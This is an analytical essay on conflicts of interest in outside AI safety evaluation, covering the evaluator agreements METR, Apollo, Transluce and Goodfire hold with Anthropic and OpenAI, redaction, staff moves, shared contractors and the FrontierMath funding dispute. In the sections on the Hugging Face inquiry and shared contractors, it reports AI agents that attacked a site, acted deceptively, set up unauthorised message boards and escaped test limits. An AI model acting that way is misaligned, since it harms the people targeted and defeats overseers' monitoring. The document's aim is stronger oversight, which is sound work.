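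METR will search for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access it agreed with OpenAI. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended.

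| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Model versions and records from one training run | Pre-approved models and safety documents | "Deep access", not defined |
| Duration | None reported | Four months | None reported | None reported | None reported |
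| Staff the evaluator can consult | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | None reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | None reported |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |
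| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports | Findings after redaction | Findings after redaction | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Conditions on shares and dependence | No shares in Anthropic; no financial or operational dependence | None reported; Apollo has its own recusal rule | None reported; METR takes no payment | None reported | None reported |

"None reported" means only that press accounts of the agreement mentioned no such term. OpenAI has said in general that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, a weaker requirement than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's condition is hard to apply strictly even to METR. An organisation that uses Anthropic's free tokens for everyday research partly depends on the company to operate, although METR could now afford to pay for them.

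Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or decide whether they come back. Anthropic chose METR, set the conditions for promotion between tiers, and acted voluntarily throughout. METR's public right to object therefore depends on its willingness to annoy a company that could decline to continue the arrangement.

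### Redaction in practice

On 5 November METR published the results of its earlier study at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

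Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. He also said the study was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not test the narrower redaction categories that METR has there.

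McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it justifies withholding the evidence that matters most. If the causes of fast progress are dangerous to publish, then the more alarming METR's evidence is, the stronger Anthropic's case for removing it. Besides the data behind one estimate, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR told readers that it had seen no major bottlenecks likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but that it was not confident about this. Readers would have learned a great deal from the reasons for both statements.

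METR published its main finding despite the redactions, and complained about what was missing. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the report, said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her comment is evidence that METR's staff still felt able to criticise Anthropic, even with limits on what they could disclose.

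Even so, an estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, though it alarmed people who want slower development, may have pleased investors who hoped for faster growth when the company was about to sell shares. A report on a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, published at the same moment, would better test how the company uses its redaction right when a finding can only hurt it.

### The case against OpenAI's terms

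OpenAI's agreements drew more criticism than Anthropic's, mainly because Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to employees, and argued that such conversations help evaluators find what they have overlooked.

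The magazine Mother Jones added that in many cases OpenAI gets to approve each member of the assessors' teams. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones disclosed a conflict of its own, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but anyone can compare the footnote with METR's proposal.

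OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI also said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be right, because the one-page accord had no rules for how reviews should work. But meeting the accord does not resolve the complaint about Altman's promise, which went further.

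Mowshowitz was also disappointed with the terms but was more generous than most of the critics. He thought OpenAI had picked four good organisations and deserved some credit for letting them in voluntarily. A narrow scope has some advantages for readers. Apollo has to reach a conclusion on each of four stated claims and list the questions it could not assess, so it will be fairly obvious if OpenAI has kept it from examining one of those claims. METR's much broader access at Anthropic comes with no such list, so readers may find it harder to notice what METR never looked at.

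The rules on what employees tell Apollo are a more serious problem. Apollo can publish what they say only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had not worked for part of a training run, Apollo could look for the fault in the records it has access to. If it found nothing, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but readers would not learn whether the refusal concerned a trivial error or a serious one.

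If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask, but it does little for an employee who knows about a problem Apollo has not discovered and does not want a manager to find out who raised it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only with real employee-level access.

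## Staff moves and shared contractors

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had previously worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests developers' advanced models. While there, in July 2025, he and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, were joint lead authors on a paper about reading models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Their co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. By the autumn of 2026 both men worked at OpenAI, and they lost their jobs there in the same week.

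Developers, nonprofits, foundations and government bodies recruit from the same small group of people who know how to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. An analyst may therefore have to judge the work of a former colleague or a potential employer.

### Who moves where

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. METR's website now lists Tom Cunningham, an economist who also left OpenAI, as technical staff. eWeek covered his departure in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI could study hard subjects, but that people also expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it was putting AI into the world.

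Balesni moved in the opposite direction, from Apollo to OpenAI. Korbak and Christiano came to OpenAI from government; Christiano worked at the US AI Safety Institute before joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Governments also recruit from developers. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI before taking senior posts at the UK institute, which METR lists among its funders. Ajeya Cotra spent years at the foundation Open Philanthropy before joining METR, and Carlsmith and Karnofsky left the foundation for Anthropic.

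Former employees know what records a developer keeps and which of its claims deserve a closer look. They may also trust old colleagues too readily (the familiarity threat) or be too harsh on a company they left in protest. Cunningham's case shows that a reader can't predict the direction of a bias from where someone used to work, though it doesn't show that he is biased in either direction.

An analyst who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. But developers hire evaluators for their skill at finding faults, so a sharp report could also help the analyst get hired. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the finding. A clever technical discovery would impress the people who interview the analyst, but a conclusion that management had misled the public would not. The hope of a job could therefore lead evaluators to focus on faults in models rather than the conduct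 of companies. This would be hard to notice because their reports would still look critical.

Self-review is easier to avoid, because an organisation can find out what its new recruit built. Someone who designed a monitoring system at OpenAI should not assess that system for METR. The problem also fades as the developer replaces its systems, while friendships may last for decades. Someone who moves the other way, from an evaluator to a developer, knows which kinds of misbehaviour the evaluator's tests miss. The developer could use that knowledge to build a safer model, or to build one that passes the tests without being safer.

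The rules that evaluators publish mostly concern money. Apollo Research's recusal rule covers financial interests, and its published norms do not mention former jobs or friendships. Apollo presented those norms as only part of its internal policy, so it may have unpublished rules on both.

### The team behind the Hugging Face inquiry

Three people carried out the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk as METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt as a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. Redwood's edition of the report gave Greenblatt's title as chief scientist at Redwood. By late November, METR's website listed him among its technical staff.

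All three investigators were working for METR at the time, so the inquiry was less of a joint effort than the names of two organisations suggest. The report gives one team's view, not the same view reached independently by two organisations. Greenblatt's later appearance on METR's staff list does not cast doubt on his findings, because METR had no obvious reason to reward him for a particular conclusion about OpenAI.

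According to CNBC, OpenAI enlisted the team, but that does not establish who picked the three individuals. The two sides reached their agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. Speed matters after a serious incident, but starting so soon left little time to look for people with fewer ties to the company. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. That question was reasonable, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to attribute some of the blame to the test.

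The team took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free model access. Most of this went on AI agents that read the transcripts, so the access was closer to free use of a laboratory than to a fee. It still made the team dependent on OpenAI, whose usage limit controlled how fast the work could go. OpenAI eventually raised that limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it has not mitigated. In their report, Wijk and colleagues disclosed the free access and their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. Both disclosures concern METR's relations with developers. The report's table of contents has no section on conflicts of interest, and its account of the investigation process does not discuss the three investigators' shares, former employers or friends at OpenAI. They may have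 had nothing to declare, but it would have been useful to say so.

The investigators' handling of OpenAI's data is the best evidence that they were not too trusting. During their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. They sampled 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their transcripts. They told OpenAI that they probably had a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The investigators estimated that their final collection captured slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

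A team that trusted OpenAI's assurances would not have run that check. OpenAI also deserves some credit for confirming an awkward result and then supplying more data. But the check could not help with questions outside the agreed scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate.

Cotra was blunter in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which, unlike the report, OpenAI had no right to redact. She said that, compared with the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and warned that AI companies could "paper over these problems". The post is good evidence that working closely with OpenAI had not made her reluctant to alarm its customers. But her strong views are also a reason to want a colleague on such a team who expects less from the next model.

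A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the word "independent", arguing that no other industry would use it for a report that the company could redact, written by people whose future access depended on the company's goodwill. The same commenter thought the investigators had done a great job and blamed OpenAI for the terms. This seems fair, because the inquiry's known weaknesses come mainly from its scope and OpenAI's control over it. Three investigators with no previous ties to the field would have faced the same restrictions.

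### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI said it had dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third employee for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", CNBC reported. Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed the two men's account, saying that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with several.

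Both accounts could be true. An employee who describes an unreleased model to an evaluator may raise a safety concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same message. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the employees had shared, whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI had previously tolerated similar messages. Neither side's description is enough, because Balesni and Korbak have an interest in protecting their reputations and OpenAI in defending its decision.

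OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, relaying a report by The Information). Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that his supposed leak was a safety and security document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI has said it disagrees with many of his claims about its work. People in a small field are used to asking friends at other organizations for comments, which a developer's lawyers may regard as leaking.

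Evaluators can learn a lot from talking to employees. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI let the investigators speak to nine of its researchers in some depth. One said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents had acted on requests from strangers on the message board. This was a valuable lead, although investigating it was out of scope. Several researchers also said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Without these conversations, an outsider might not have known what records to ask for.

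An evaluator can use an informal tip from a friend at a developer in the same way, by asking for the relevant records without quoting the friend. This is especially useful under agreements such as Apollo's with OpenAI, which restrict what an evaluator may publish from conversations with staff.

An evaluator that relies on tips from friends will hear most about the companies where it has friends. METR has former OpenAI employees on its staff and probably has far fewer contacts at DeepSeek, so it could conclude very little from a lack of rumours about DeepSeek. An evaluator may also feel obliged to soften a report to protect the person who helped with it, or may believe a friend's grievance too easily. Friends' tips could expose trade secrets that developers need to protect.

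The employee takes most of the risk, since sharing confidential information with an evaluator might end their career, while the evaluator might lose a contract. Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly in October, employees who don't know exactly what the rules allow will probably say less than they're permitted to. That would prevent some leaks of commercial secrets, as OpenAI wants, but also some warnings to evaluators, which OpenAI says it doesn't want to prevent. OpenAI could reduce the loss of warnings by telling staff plainly which safety concerns they may raise with an assessor and how.

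### When developers share a contractor

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment. An outsider with the same training and habits as the developer's staff offers less protection. The same problem arises across developers when they hire the same outsider.

In 2025, Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, contributed cybersecurity testing to the assessments of two competitors' models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A reader who saw reassuring results for both models might have taken them as independent evidence, although both results would have depended partly on one company's methods.

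Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each commission a test for a dangerous ability that all their models have, and that each test has a 5% chance of missing it. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is:

**0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000**

If all three developers use the same contractor and the same flawed test, the chance that they all miss the ability is 5%. If their tests overlap only partly, and a shared flaw accounts for 3 percentage points of each test's 5% miss rate, all three will still miss it at least 3% of the time, about 240 times as often as with unrelated tests.

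This applies to nonprofits as much as to contractors. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a gap in its methods could lead it to overlook the same problem at each. But an evaluator that sees several developers' models can also notice a pattern that no single company would, and can correct a faulty test for all of them at once.

The Hugging Face investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under study. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were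 not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Contractors can also cause incidents. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by third parties, with some safeguards reduced for the tests. Two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended limits. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with its models' growing capabilities.

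When a surprisingly capable model and a contractor's configuration both contribute to a testing incident, the contractor would rather blame the model, especially if other developers use the same set-up and might ask for their money back. The developer would rather blame the configuration, because it wants to sell the model. If the contractor investigates the incident, it is reviewing its own work for a customer it wants to keep. The developer may not press the contractor hard, because there are few specialist testers and replacing one takes time.

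OpenAI's partners did report the problems, which is evidence against the most cynical view of contractors. A harder test would be if a contractor, while working for one developer, found a fault that might also affect its work for another. The second developer would need a warning, but confidentiality could prevent the contractor from explaining where the warning came from.

### Could anyone else do the work?

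Defenders of all these ties usually argue that people without them could not do the job. Someone who has never worked with advanced models might not know how developers store transcripts, what a chain of thought can and can't reveal, or when an engineer's explanation is implausible. A team from outside the field would also need time to learn, and the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the supply of evaluators was "not robust enough right now". A long cooling-off period between jobs would reduce that supply further.

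This defence is right about some of the work. The messages on the board were in a dense shorthand that the investigators found hard to follow, and they had to work out what agents were trying to do from fragments of reasoning. But their most important check on OpenAI was to draw a random sample of messages and see whether the records could account for them, a technique any financial auditor would recognise. The investigation also needed people who could reconstruct a computer break-in, which many security specialists who have never worked for an AI developer can do.

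Experience at a developer is therefore a good reason to include someone on the team, but not a reason to choose only people who have it. METR could have paired its three investigators with an accident investigator or a forensic accountant who had no friends in AI and didn't want to work in it. That person would have understood less of what OpenAI's researchers said, but would have had less reason to care whether the researchers liked the report.

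## What disclosure does and does not do

Disclosure is the easiest way to deal with a conflict of interest, because nobody has to sell shares, leave a job or turn down work. The conflicted person tells someone else about the tie, who decides what to do. How much this achieves depends mainly on whether the person told can still change how the work is done.

### Telling an employer

Many disclosures go only to an employer. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers disclose certain financial interests so that the university, not the researcher, can decide whether a conflict exists. SRI, a nonprofit research institute, gives that decision to an ethics officer, who can impose conditions such as full public disclosure or an independent monitor (SRI, 2023).

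The foundation Coefficient Giving demands more of the staff who investigate and recommend grants. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each of them to keep a list of financial interests and relationships that might overlap with their grants. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. They update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers review it and recommend what to do about each conflict, which can mean telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must also make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict. Failing to disclose a conflict may count against staff at work, but nobody is penalised for disclosing too much.

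This covers the friendships and former jobs that evaluators' published rules mostly leave out, and it happens early enough for someone else to take over. But the lawyers' recommendation depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. AI safety is a small field, so everyone qualified may have a similar conflict, and a serious conflict could then get only a mild remedy.

Outsiders can read a summary of Coefficient's policy but not the lists. An organisation that Coefficient has turned down cannot find out whether the investigator's close friend runs a competing group, or how often the lawyers take anyone off a grant. But people will tell a lawyer about a romantic partner whose name they would not want on a website, so Coefficient probably gets franker declarations by keeping them private.

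Coefficient would rather its staff avoid some ties altogether, even if they would disclose them. It generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of organisations it funds or might fund, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their work at Coefficient. It suggests that they become board observers or give detailed feedback instead. The policy summary it published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, had no section on board service. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was the kind of arrangement Coefficient now discourages, though the new section doesn't mention OpenAI.

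### Telling the public

A reader who learns of a conflict from a published report can trust the report less or check certain parts of it more closely, but cannot reassign the work.

METR promises to disclose any conflicts it has not mitigated, which leaves METR to decide which ones it has. Suppose an analyst has a close friend on the team she is assessing, and METR asks a colleague to check her work. METR might consider the conflict mitigated and leave it out of the report, although some readers would think one colleague's check was not enough. It would be better to publish both the conflict and the remedy, at least when the person with the conflict wrote the conclusions.

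METR has been most open about its dealings with developers, such as OpenAI's right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which few readers could have discovered. But the Hugging Face report did not cover the investigators' personal ties, so readers cannot tell whether there were none or nobody asked.

Secrecy about new models makes disclosure harder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to METR's funding and relationships with developers as well as to technical information. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they use a codename. METR can hardly announce such a relationship while the work is under way, and people inside the organisation cannot declare a conflict with a project they have not heard of. A standing list like Coefficient's would solve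 the second problem, since whoever assigns the work could check the list without revealing the project.

Evaluators have started to agree on common rules. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, to which several evaluation organisations belong, published a standard called AEF-1, by Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Its main conditions, as summarised by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, are that an evaluator has sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

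SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by disclosing in every public report whether it asked the company to cover the cost of the assessment or accepted no money. It also discloses other relevant conflicts, and it does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable. If there are redactions, SecureBio says whether they materially affect its conclusions. This is especially useful because a reader who knows only that something is missing can't tell whether it matters.

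None of these promises works if the report is never published, because the disclosure would appear in the report itself. Anthropic's lowest tier of outside evaluators, which includes SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic refused, the disclosure of its power to refuse would go unpublished too.

A declaration also does not reveal which evaluators a developer chose not to work with. Adan and colleagues point out that the AEF-1 standard presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be judged by it. A developer could turn down a strict evaluator because of its terms and hire a more accommodating one, whose report might then meet every condition in the standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want both mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable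 auditor.

### Who knew what about FrontierMath

The best-documented failure of disclosure in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems by then. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and to avoid discussing the problems by email or working on them in shared online editors.

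On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

The acknowledgement left out the most important facts, which were that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. These details emerged only after a LessWrong user complained, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the company's involvement. The user believed most of them had expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the test. On 21 January 2025, Fortune covered the critics' reaction in *‘Manipulative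 and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025).

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum that it had been a mistake not to be more open. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and how much of the data OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have insisted on being able to be open with the mathematicians. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the company.

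Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account of the contract. It said that Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, but had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring them. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name and the details of the deal. In that case, the contract explains why the public did not hear about OpenAI in November, but Epoch itself failed to tell many mathematicians that any AI company was involved.

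OpenAI also controlled when Epoch could disclose the funding. Epoch asked for permission before it introduced FrontierMath in November, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. For about the first six weeks, journalists and researchers formed their opinions of the benchmark without knowing that a developer had paid for it.

The correction was itself inaccurate. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch could independently verify a model's abilities using a separate "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI had no access to. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing this set and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model on it, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. Epoch then clarified that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

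Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. It did not give up OpenAI's funding, and had accepted a further commission from the company for harder problems.

### What earlier disclosure would have changed

The mathematicians had the most to gain from earlier disclosure. Some had probably agreed to help because they thought they were building an independent warning system for dangerous progress, and might have refused to write problems for a developer. They could not undo that choice once they had handed over their work. A private message from Epoch before they started would have been enough to let them decide, even if the public had learned nothing until December.

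Earlier disclosure would also have helped people interpret the o3 result. Someone who knew on 20 December that OpenAI owned most of the problems and solutions would have treated the 25.2% as the company's own claim about a test it had paid for. Without that knowledge, it was natural to assume that o3 had been tested on problems OpenAI had never seen.

But disclosure could not have shown whether the score was right. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was hard to see how anyone could check it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by testing many experimental models on FrontierMath and keeping the changes that raised the score. Its competitors could not do this without the same data. A prompt and complete announcement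 in November would have left OpenAI with the same advantage.

A holdout set addresses this problem more directly, because a model that does well only on problems its developer has seen will do worse on the others. Fifty problems are few, though. If a model can truly solve a quarter of such problems, then 95% of the time its score on a random 50 will fall within about 12 percentage points of 25%:

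**1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.12**

The set could therefore reveal that a model had memorised the answers, but not that OpenAI's access had raised its score by a few points.

In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, which put the model closer to 10%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model in December, and FrontierMath had changed since then, so cheating is not the only possible explanation for the gap. OpenAI's money had at least not stopped Epoch from publishing a result that was awkward for OpenAI. Readers also learned more about o3 from the test than they could have from any statement about funding.

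The prospect of disclosure might have changed the deal itself. If Epoch had known from the start that it would have to tell every mathematician about OpenAI's access, the risk of losing contributors would have given it a strong argument for withholding more of the solutions from the company. This benefit is speculative, but some experimental evidence supports it.

### Experiments with conflicted advisers

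In the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked some participants to estimate how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser, another participant who could examine the jars closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

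The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate. They paid others more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. They told half of the estimators paired with these advisers about the conflict. The table gives the average amounts, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Difference |
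|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they set their guesses $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the larger discount did not fully offset the increase. The estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

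Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects to be discounted can exaggerate further to compensate. Disclosure may also make exaggeration feel more acceptable, because the estimator has been warned. The estimators had difficulty correcting for the bias because they knew which way the advice leaned but not how far, and because a suggested number is hard to ignore.

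The finding about advisers probably doesn't apply well to AI evaluators. The advisers were strangers in a laboratory who had no reputation to protect and could not refuse the conflict. METR publishes repeatedly under its own name, to readers who include rival experts, and would lose a great deal if it were caught exaggerating. The finding about estimators seems more relevant. A reader who had learned in December 2024 that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath would still not have known whether to take two points or 15 off o3's score.

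Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure worked better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers knew that the person they were advising would be told about the conflict, more of them turned it down so that they could declare they had none. The researchers suggested that people dislike being seen as biased. METR disclosed gifts from developers' employees as a conflicting incentive and later stopped taking them, which fits this pattern, though it may have had other reasons.

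Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could also make advisers less biased when the setting reminded them of a duty to put clients first. Doctors have such a norm. AI evaluation is too new a field to assume it has one, though standards like AEF-1 may help to create it. These experiments suggest that analysts should declare a tie before the work starts, while they can still give it up or be more careful because of it, rather than on the day of publication.

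Readers can also overreact to disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and declared funding. Doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. An evaluator could similarly lose trust by declaring a fee, while a competitor that hid one seemed more independent. This is a strong reason to make everyone declare the same things in the same form.

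### What a useful declaration would contain

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a good starting list of what to disclose. Researchers should report funding and in-kind support, including free access to a company's models, and flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. Everyone involved should declare financial and non-financial conflicts, using the forms that medical journals use. Researchers should document who controlled the design, the analysis and the decision to publish.

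The cases in AI evaluation suggest a few additions. The evaluator should disclose both the amount it received and the share of its income that amount represents, because $200,000 could be most of one nonprofit's budget and a negligible part of Accenture's. It should say who owns the test and who has seen the answers, which Epoch's acknowledgement left out, and name the questions that the developer refused to let it study. If its staff hold no shares, it should say so, because readers cannot tell what an omission means. It should also declare large donors' holdings in the developer.

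Evaluators should disclose remedies alongside conflicts, so that readers can judge whether the remedies were adequate. If the evaluator has simply removed a conflicted person, as Apollo Research does when someone has a financial interest, a short statement is enough. Evaluators should also mention former employers and job applications, but friendships are better left to an internal list that someone outside the assessment team reviews.

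Evaluators and developers have to settle most disclosure terms before they sign a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that their agreements cover independence and conflicts of interest as well as access and security. The agreement should also let the evaluator publish its declaration of interests even if the developer blocks the report. Epoch had to ask its sponsor for permission to name it, and any evaluator that signs a similar clause will have the same problem.

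A declaration by Larkfield, an imaginary nonprofit, about its assessment of a model from an imaginary developer, Corvane, might read:

> Corvane paid Larkfield $180,000 for this assessment, which is 6% of Larkfield's income this year. The fee did not depend on the result. Corvane also provided free model access worth about $90,000, which Larkfield used only for this work. One donor, who supplies 11% of Larkfield's income, owns shares in Corvane but did not see the report before publication. Larkfield wrote and owns the tests. Corvane has seen the questions in one of the four tests and none of the answers. Corvane refused one of the six topics Larkfield proposed, which was its monitoring of AI agents used inside the company. Corvane could remove trade secrets but could not change the conclusions. It removed two passages, one of which contained most of the evidence for the second conclusion,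 so readers cannot check that conclusion. None of the five assessors, their spouses or their partners owns shares in Corvane or a competing developer. One assessor worked at Corvane until 2025 and did not assess anything she had helped to build. Another, who applied unsuccessfully for a job there last year, ran tests but did not write the conclusions. Larkfield sells no safety products, but it supports a law that would require developers to buy assessments like this one, and it would probably gain work if the law passed. Larkfield's lawyer, who does not work on assessments, reviewed the assessors' interests before testing began and again before publication. The contract allows Larkfield to publish this declaration even if Corvane prevents it from publishing the report.

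## What divestment removes and what it leaves

The main argument for divestment is that it can remove a financial incentive that disclosure only reveals. Readers who learn that an analyst owns shares in an AI developer still have to guess how much the shares affected her work. They don't have to guess if she gives up the shares before she starts. But people use the word "divest" for several different transactions, and some leave most of the incentive in place.

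### Ways to give up a stake

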